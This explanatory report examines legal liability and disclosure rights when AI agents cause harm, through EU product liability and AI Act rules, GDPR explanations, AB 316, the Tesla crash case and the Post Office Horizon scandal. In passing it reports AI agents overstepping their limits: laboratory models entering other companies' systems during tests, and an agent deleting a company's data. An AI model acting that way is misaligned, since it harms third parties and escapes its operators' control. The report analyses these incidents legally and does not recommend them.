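Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises this as a problem for agents in general, since negligence may be inadequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The law already tolerates such losses elsewhere, for example when a careful driver hits someone. But the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that negligence gives people a reason to be careful and no reason to do the risky thing less often. A careful bank pays nothing for the remaining errors, however many decisions it automates. Under strict liability it would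 pay for each error and would have to consider whether the automation was still worthwhile. The difference is trivial when the loss is €438, but it would matter a great deal for an agent that could shut down a hospital's computers.

The standard of reasonable care for agents is also uncertain, because there is little established practice to compare a company's conduct with. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct which looks reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards harden. This leaves both companies and claimants unsure whether a court would find that a company had taken enough care.

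### Defective products

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive, which still covers older products. Software, whose status was long disputed, now counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

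The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, although the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions can make this easier. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. Matthias's robot dog would therefore be a fairly easy case. A household robot that gallops into a child is unsafe, and the family need not show that its maker should have foreseen the galloping. The maker could avoid liability only on narrow grounds, for instance by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a defence that member states may abolish.

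If a defective component caused the harm, both the component's maker and the manufacturer of the whole product are liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. A component can be software or a digital service that the product depends on. So a company that supplied the dog's vision software could have to pay for the child's injury, but it has a defence if the defect was due to the dog's design or the manufacturer's instructions. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative. Manufacturers also stay liable for defects caused by their own later updates, and anyone else who substantially modifies the product takes on a manufacturer's liability.

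The list of recoverable damage is short:

- death and injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property that people use only for work;
- loss or corruption of data, unless somebody uses the data professionally.

The directive's preamble states that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. Moss's loss is purely economic, so he would probably get nothing. If the refusal led to diagnosed depression, he could try to claim for that, but he would have to persuade a court that a lending agent that fetches the wrong file is unsafe rather than just inaccurate. PocketOS could not have used the directive either, because only individuals can claim and its data was commercial, but a person whose agent deleted family photographs could claim for their loss.

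In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for cases like Moss's, the AI Liability Directive. It would have left national rules on fault in place but made it easier to obtain evidence and to prove that a company's fault had led to what an AI system did. It would have covered whatever losses national law recognised, including discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over AI in the EU therefore depend on 27 sets of national rules.

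### Developer and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers and deployers, but it creates no new right to damages. The Munich judges observed that under the Act, people like the publisher can only complain to the authorities. The authorities can fine a company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

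Most of the duties fall on the developer, Ostrand, which has to manage the agent's risks, test it, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and check that it complies before selling it. Larkfield has to follow Ostrand's instructions, monitor how the agent works, assign competent people to oversee it, and make sure that any input data the bank controls suits the purpose. If the instructions told banks to compare dates of birth and Larkfield did not, Larkfield is in breach. If the agent searched by name and the instructions did not mention it, Ostrand is more likely to be in breach. A civil court may treat a breach as evidence of negligence, so the division of duties can matter to Moss even though the fine goes to the state.

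Under Article 25, Larkfield would take on the developer's duties in any of these situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, for example by offering Ostrand's agent to smaller banks as "Larkfield Lend". Sending letters in the bank's name probably does not count, because the name is then on the letter and not on the system. The two companies can also agree in a contract to divide the duties differently.
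- It substantially modifies a high-risk system. Rewriting the search to leave out the date of birth would probably qualify, if Ostrand's own check of compliance had not allowed for such a change.
- It uses another kind of system for a high-risk purpose. A bank that told a general office assistant to assess borrowers would become the developer of a credit-scoring system, and its managers might not realise it.

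Ostrand would then no longer count as the developer of that system. It would still have to cooperate with the bank and give it the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system. Companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its developer on the information and technical access they will provide. Free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt.

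### Blaming autonomy

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out one version of Air Canada's argument. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that somebody else shares the blame. The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong.

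In the harder version of the loan case, Ostrand could not defend itself in a California court by saying that the agent had dropped the date of birth on its own. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen this, but its own tests had shown the omission once in every 1,000 searches. If the tests had not shown the omission, the argument might have succeeded, and AB 316 would not have helped Moss.

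Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said audit trails showed that supposedly rogue systems had followed people's orders. If he is right, most such cases are easy, because a person gave the order. His factual claim does not settle who should pay when the trail shows that nobody gave one. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone intended harm, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the commission could no longer use its usual shortcut for recovering consumers' money.

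The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This works only if creators are in fact liable, which several lawyers doubt. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Weil warned in October that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody liable under current law.

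Two proposals in Congress would fill the gap in different ways. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable when they have not reasonably restricted their models' ability to hack, a standard close to negligence. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

### When the laboratory runs its own model

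Several AI laboratories' models entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. The OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic, Google and Meta reported other cases. These cases ought to be legally simpler than Moss's. The laboratory built the model, ran it and chose the test, so it cannot blame a supplier or a customer. The company whose systems the model entered had no contract with the laboratory and had not agreed to any risk.

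It is still unclear which law the laboratory broke. Stanciuc notes that the main US hacking law requires intent. That law can apply to agents. In March 2026, a federal court blocked a Perplexity shopping agent that logged in to people's Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. But Perplexity had built its agent to log in to those accounts, while presumably nobody at the laboratories wanted a model to enter a stranger's computers.

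Schneier's comparison with human agents has the same difficulty. If a laboratory's employee had broken into another company's systems during a test, the laboratory would often have to pay, because an employer is liable for an employee's wrong. But that liability requires a wrong, and current law does not treat a model as capable of committing one. A court could instead treat the model's conduct as the laboratory's own, as the Munich judges did with Google's text. It would then have to decide what the laboratory "intended" by an act its staff did not know about.

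European law has gaps here too. The product directive does not cover a product before its maker releases it. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether that exception covers a test that was meant to stay inside the laboratory.

That leaves negligence, for which the affected company would have to prove that the laboratory did not take reasonable care to contain its model. The laboratory would hold most of the evidence. Later claimants may find this easier, because after several public incidents no laboratory can plausibly claim that it could not have foreseen another. The Hawley-Murphy bill would still require a claimant to show that the limits on the model were unreasonable, while Trahan's draft would require only proof that the model had caused the harm.

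The argument for strict liability seems stronger here than anywhere else. Courts already impose it on people who keep wild animals or use explosives, because these activities remain dangerous even when done carefully. A laboratory likewise chooses to run the test, benefits from the results and can buy insurance, while the other company can do little to protect itself. The main objection is that laboratories might test less, and so release models whose dangerous abilities they had not discovered. This objection has merit, but releasing an untested model would expose the laboratory to larger claims later, which would give it a reason to spend money on containment instead of testing less.

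### Should an AI system be a legal person?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not take up the idea. In 2024 Utah prohibited its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

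Legal personhood does not require a mind, so the proposal is less strange than it sounds. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. If the lending agent were a legal person, Moss could sue it without finding out whether the mistake was Ostrand's or Larkfield's, and it would pay him from its own fund or insurance. The fund could also cover losses that reasonable care could not have prevented, such as the one caused by the double with the same name and date of birth. The fund would still exist if the company behind the agent had disappeared.

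The strongest objection is that an agent has only as much money as its owner gives it. Suppose Larkfield puts €50,000 into the agent's fund and the agent wrongly refuses 40 people, who lose €4,000 each. They are owed €160,000 and would receive

$$\frac{50{,}000}{160{,}000}\approx 31\%$$

of it, while the bank would keep everything it had earned from the agent's other decisions. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability in this way. Legislators could insist on a bigger fund or on insurance. But they could just as well require Larkfield to insure itself against its agent's mistakes, and that would not involve creating a new kind of person.

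Supporters can rightly reply that companies already limit their losses by putting risky business into subsidiaries, as Ostrand could. But a subsidiary has directors, who have legal duties and a reason to avoid being sued again. Emptying an agent's fund affects nobody's behaviour unless the owner has to refill it, in which case the owner still pays.

Some people favour personhood for a different reason. If AI systems turned out to be capable of suffering, they might deserve legal protection for their own sake. The law could give them rights without making them defendants, just as it protects animals from cruelty without allowing them to be sued.

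Legal personhood for AI agents would be most useful to people harmed by an untraceable agent, since they have nobody else to sue. But a fraudster who hides behind an agent is unlikely to have registered it or paid into a fund for it. A better arrangement might be a compensation body financed by AI companies. EU countries have similar bodies for people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, usually funded by the insurance industry.

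## What affected people and courts can demand to see

Moss knows the reason in the letter is wrong, but he has very little evidence at first because he has not seen the log and may not know it exists. In the EU he can ask for an explanation under data protection law and perhaps under the AI Act. If a case goes to court, other rules determine what a company must hand over and what a judge may presume if it does not.

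### A refused phone contract

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. The organisation must normally respond within a month, free of charge. If a fully automated decision seriously affects someone, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system.

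In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can demand to see about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not adequately explained itself. The agency gave her no further information, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough.

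CK went to a second Austrian court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed at least her own data, the formula, the value the agency gave to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the answer.

The European judges, by contrast, held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company cannot refuse to explain a system on the grounds that it is complicated. The judges added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

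This could work very well for Moss or very badly. Suppose the scoring tool takes off 90 points for each default and adds one point for every €5 of monthly income. Moss's application scored 412 and the cut-off was 500, so it fell 88 points short. Larkfield could truthfully tell him either of these things:

- With one default fewer, the score would have been 502, and he would have passed.
- With €440 more income a month, the score would have been 500, and he would have passed.

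From the answer about defaults, Moss would see the mistake immediately, because he has none, whereas after the answer about income he would look for better-paid work. The judgment does not specify which answer a company should give, so Moss should ask for the data as well. According to the judges, the right to check that one's data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15, not from the right to an explanation. Moss would therefore have that right even if a person had made the decision.

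### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a fuller answer would reveal a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data in such cases. The judges ruled that a country cannot decide the question in advance. If a company thinks an answer would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Ostrand's scoring formula might well stay secret under this procedure, but Larkfield could not use its secrecy as a reason to tell Moss nothing.

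The file on the other Daniel Moss needs similar care. The judges prefer answers that respect everybody's rights, and Larkfield could give one by telling Moss only which identifying details matched.

The judgment gives people less help finding out whether an explanation is true. CK could see that something was wrong because her good score contradicted the refusal, but most false explanations fit the result, as "poor repayment history" does. The judges did not adopt the expert's list of scores as a general requirement. An authority or a court can compare the explanation with the company's records, but only if the company kept them. If Larkfield had no record of the search, it could describe what the agent normally does but not the procedure it "actually applied" to Moss.

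### Article 86 of the AI Act

Suppose Pryce had read the file and confirmed the refusal. Larkfield could then argue that a person made the decision, and Moss might lose his right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for such cases, because it covers decisions that people base on an AI system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The table compares the two articles, using the text of the act that Osborne Clarke published.

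| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Someone whom a fully automated decision seriously affects | Someone seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system, who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Whom they ask | The organisation that decides how to use the data | The deployer |
| What they can demand | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
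| Main limits | Trade secrets and other people's data, which an authority or court weighs | No right for critical infrastructure systems; exceptions in EU or national law |

Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. Moss would need to consider that the refusal harmed his fundamental rights, but he would not have to prove it. He would ask Larkfield, which is convenient for him, but the bank would struggle to answer if Ostrand has never explained how the agent searches. Article 86 does not entitle him to see the log or Ostrand's technical documentation.

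### A right without the records

The rules on documentation and logs were supposed to start on the same day as Article 86. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. These are the main dates for the AI Act, together with the start of the product liability directive:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and most bans on certain AI practices |
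| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, without the fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 86 |
| 9 December 2026 | The new product liability directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Documentation, logging and oversight for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, as the main new duty for companies in August 2026. The act's article on application begins, "It shall apply from 2 August 2026", and then lists exceptions. The exceptions cover three sections of Chapter III, which contains the postponed duties, but not the later chapter that includes Article 86, the right to an explanation. As Mahale points out, that right therefore started sixteen months before the duties to keep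 the records that could support an explanation.

In the preamble to the Omnibus, on the official law site EUR-Lex, the legislators blame "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and the late creation of national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

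The legislators wrote that they wanted to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection" (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). It is hard to accept that protection will not fall during the delay. Vera Lúcia Raposo also criticises the law, but she thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that Brussels only bought itself more time.

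The delay seems reasonable for a developer that has to follow a detailed, unfinished standard. It is less clear why a bank should need a European standard before it records which credit file it used. The GDPR already requires Larkfield to be able to show that it handles personal data accurately, so it should not help the bank much to reply that the AI Act did not yet require a log.

### Whether Article 86 works yet

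Larkfield might argue that Article 86 covers no decisions before December 2027. The right concerns "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which classifies listed systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the act. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, so the bank could say that nobody can tell which systems the law treats as high-risk until Article 6 applies.

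An applicant could reply that Annex III lists credit scoring, and that legislators rewrote the exceptions in 2026 without adding Article 86. It would also be odd for a right to take effect in August 2026 if nobody could use it until sixteen months later.

The bank has another argument, which would still apply after the delay ends. Article 111(2) exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, unless the systems' design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could deny an explanation to someone turned down by an old, unchanged system in 2029. The preamble extends the exemption to new copies of the same type and model. But that passage discusses developers' obligations and does not mention explanations, so a court could limit the exemption to those obligations. Ostrand's agent might lose the exemption anyway if its developers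 keep changing it.

The bank's reading seems to fit the wording of the right slightly better, while the applicant's fits its purpose. Until a court decides, applicants should ask under both laws. The uncertainty matters little for Moss, because the agent refused him without anyone opening his file, and the GDPR already covers that. It matters more for people whose file a member of staff looked at briefly before confirming the result. They may not even know there is anything to ask about, because the deployer's duty to tell people it uses a listed system in decisions about them has also been postponed.

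### What a court can order

The product liability directive has its own rules on evidence, but they do not help Moss because his loss is purely financial. The rules in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive could have helped him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over bringing back similar rules.

Matthias's robot dog is a better example. Suppose the child it runs into breaks an arm, and her family sues the maker. The corrected text in EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the original wording. The family could obtain evidence as follows:

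1. They present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a medical report and a neighbour's video.
2. They ask for relevant evidence that the maker has, such as the dog's sensor log and the tests of its gait. The court orders the maker to disclose what is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the material contains trade secrets, the court can take steps to protect them, for example by limiting who may read it.
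4. The court can require the maker to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

The maker should therefore not be able to satisfy the order with a million lines of unexplained sensor readings. The preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, adds that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. It also warns against general searches for irrelevant material. The maker has a similar right to ask for the family's evidence, which might include messages about how they used the dog.

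The family normally bears the burden of proof, but in some situations the court presumes the defect or its link to the injury. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption. The rebuttals in the table are only examples.

| What the court finds | What it presumes | How the maker might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker did not disclose relevant evidence as ordered | A defect | Independent tests that show the dog was safe |
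| The dog broke a mandatory safety rule against this kind of injury | A defect | Proof that the dog was as safe as people could expect despite the breach |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | A defect | A log that shows the dog responding properly to a command |
| The dog was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The link | A video of the child falling before the dog reached her |
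| The case is excessively hard to prove, and a defect or link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Evidence that another cause was more likely |

The last presumption could matter most for AI. Machine learning is one of the complexities a court should consider, and a family does not have to explain how the dog's software works or why it makes the case difficult. The family still has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The maker can dispute both that likelihood and the claim that the case was excessively difficult.

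### Do records protect a company or expose it?

These presumptions give the maker a reason to keep good records, since a clear log is often the easiest way to rebut them. But the same log could prove the family's case, so a company might reasonably conclude it is safer to record as little as possible.

Whether that is right depends on how careful the company is and how a court treats a missing log. Suppose each accident leads to a claim for €100,000. A careful maker expects its logs to show a defect in 20% of accidents, and a careless maker expects 80%. If there is no log, a court with no special rule finds against either maker half the time. A court that presumes a defect finds against them 90% of the time. The expected cost of each claim is then:

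| | Careful maker | Careless maker |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a log | €20,000 | €80,000 |
| No log, no presumption | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| No log, presumed defect | €90,000 | €90,000 |

A careful maker is always better off keeping a log. Without the presumption, a careless maker saves €30,000 per claim by not keeping one, so the objection is correct about the companies whose logs the public most needs. The presumption removes that incentive by making a missing log cost the careless maker more than an incriminating one.

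The directive achieves this only in part. A maker has to disclose only evidence that it has, so failing to produce a log that never existed does not trigger the presumption about disclosure. According to the preamble, a court should also presume a defect if a product lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. This helps only where a law requires logging, and the AI Act's logging rules do not apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028. Postponing the AI Act's duties has therefore weakened the product directive too. A judge might still decide that the missing log made the family's case excessively difficult, but a careless maker may take that risk.

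### National laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Progress has been uneven. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption around the start of the year. In mid-2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

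On 23 October, Austria's justice ministry published a draft law to implement the EU Product Liability Directive (Wolf Theiss, *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026). By 4 December, five days before the deadline, the government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

A directive normally creates no duties for private companies until a state has turned it into national law. If the dog injured a child in Austria before then, an Austrian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it could not simply apply the new presumptions. The family might have to sue the state for its delay.

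The new national laws may also differ on how much companies must disclose. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts already did. In Sweden, an official inquiry proposed keeping the presumptions but leaving out the disclosure rules because other Swedish laws cover the subject (CMS's *Transposition Time*). This may make little difference in practice if Swedish courts can already order the same evidence.

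### The missing Tesla data

American courts have long been able to order companies to hand over documents and data. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much can depend on whether a company describes its records correctly.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

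The car sent data about the crash to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later said it did not have the data. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the data from the car's computer and found signs that Tesla had received the upload. Tesla then located the data on its servers. It said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay a further $200 million as punishment, so Tesla owed

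$$0.33\times 129+200\approx 243$$

million dollars. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said that it would appeal.

The jury did not give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the missing data affected the award. The data helped the plaintiffs reconstruct what the car had detected before the crash. But the evidence about the car also supported Tesla's best argument, that McGee had overridden the cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. A company that loses or misreports such records may weaken its own defence as well as give a jury a reason to distrust it.

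### When courts trusted the computer

In the British Post Office cases, the presumption favoured the organisation with the computer. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch as an independent business. It often also prosecuted the sub-postmaster for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

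Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised it as impractical. The courts then went back to presuming that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

A sub-postmaster could in theory challenge Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, but other people held the evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults before her trial in 2010. A jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

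Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could make money appear to be missing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in a single act in 2024. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

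The courts kept applying the presumption about computers after the convictions were quashed. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the presumption in January 2025, and it still applied when the call closed that April. The ministry suggested that any reform should not cover routine evidence, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. Some exception of this kind is sensible, because a prosecutor should not need an expert witness for every text message.

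In 2020, Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the sub-postmasters, and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a better rule. A party relying on computer records would first have to disclose the system's known errors, audits and security arrangements. The court would then decide whether the other side needed to see more. This would take little work for the owner of a well-run system, who should have such documents already. It could also have protected the sub-postmasters, because the log of known errors would have given them a reason to ask for more.

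The same rule could protect someone like Moss in England. If Larkfield accused him of fraud for hiding two defaults, a court could begin by presuming that the agent had found the right file. To challenge that presumption, he would need Ostrand's test report, which records one missing date of birth in every 1,000 searches.
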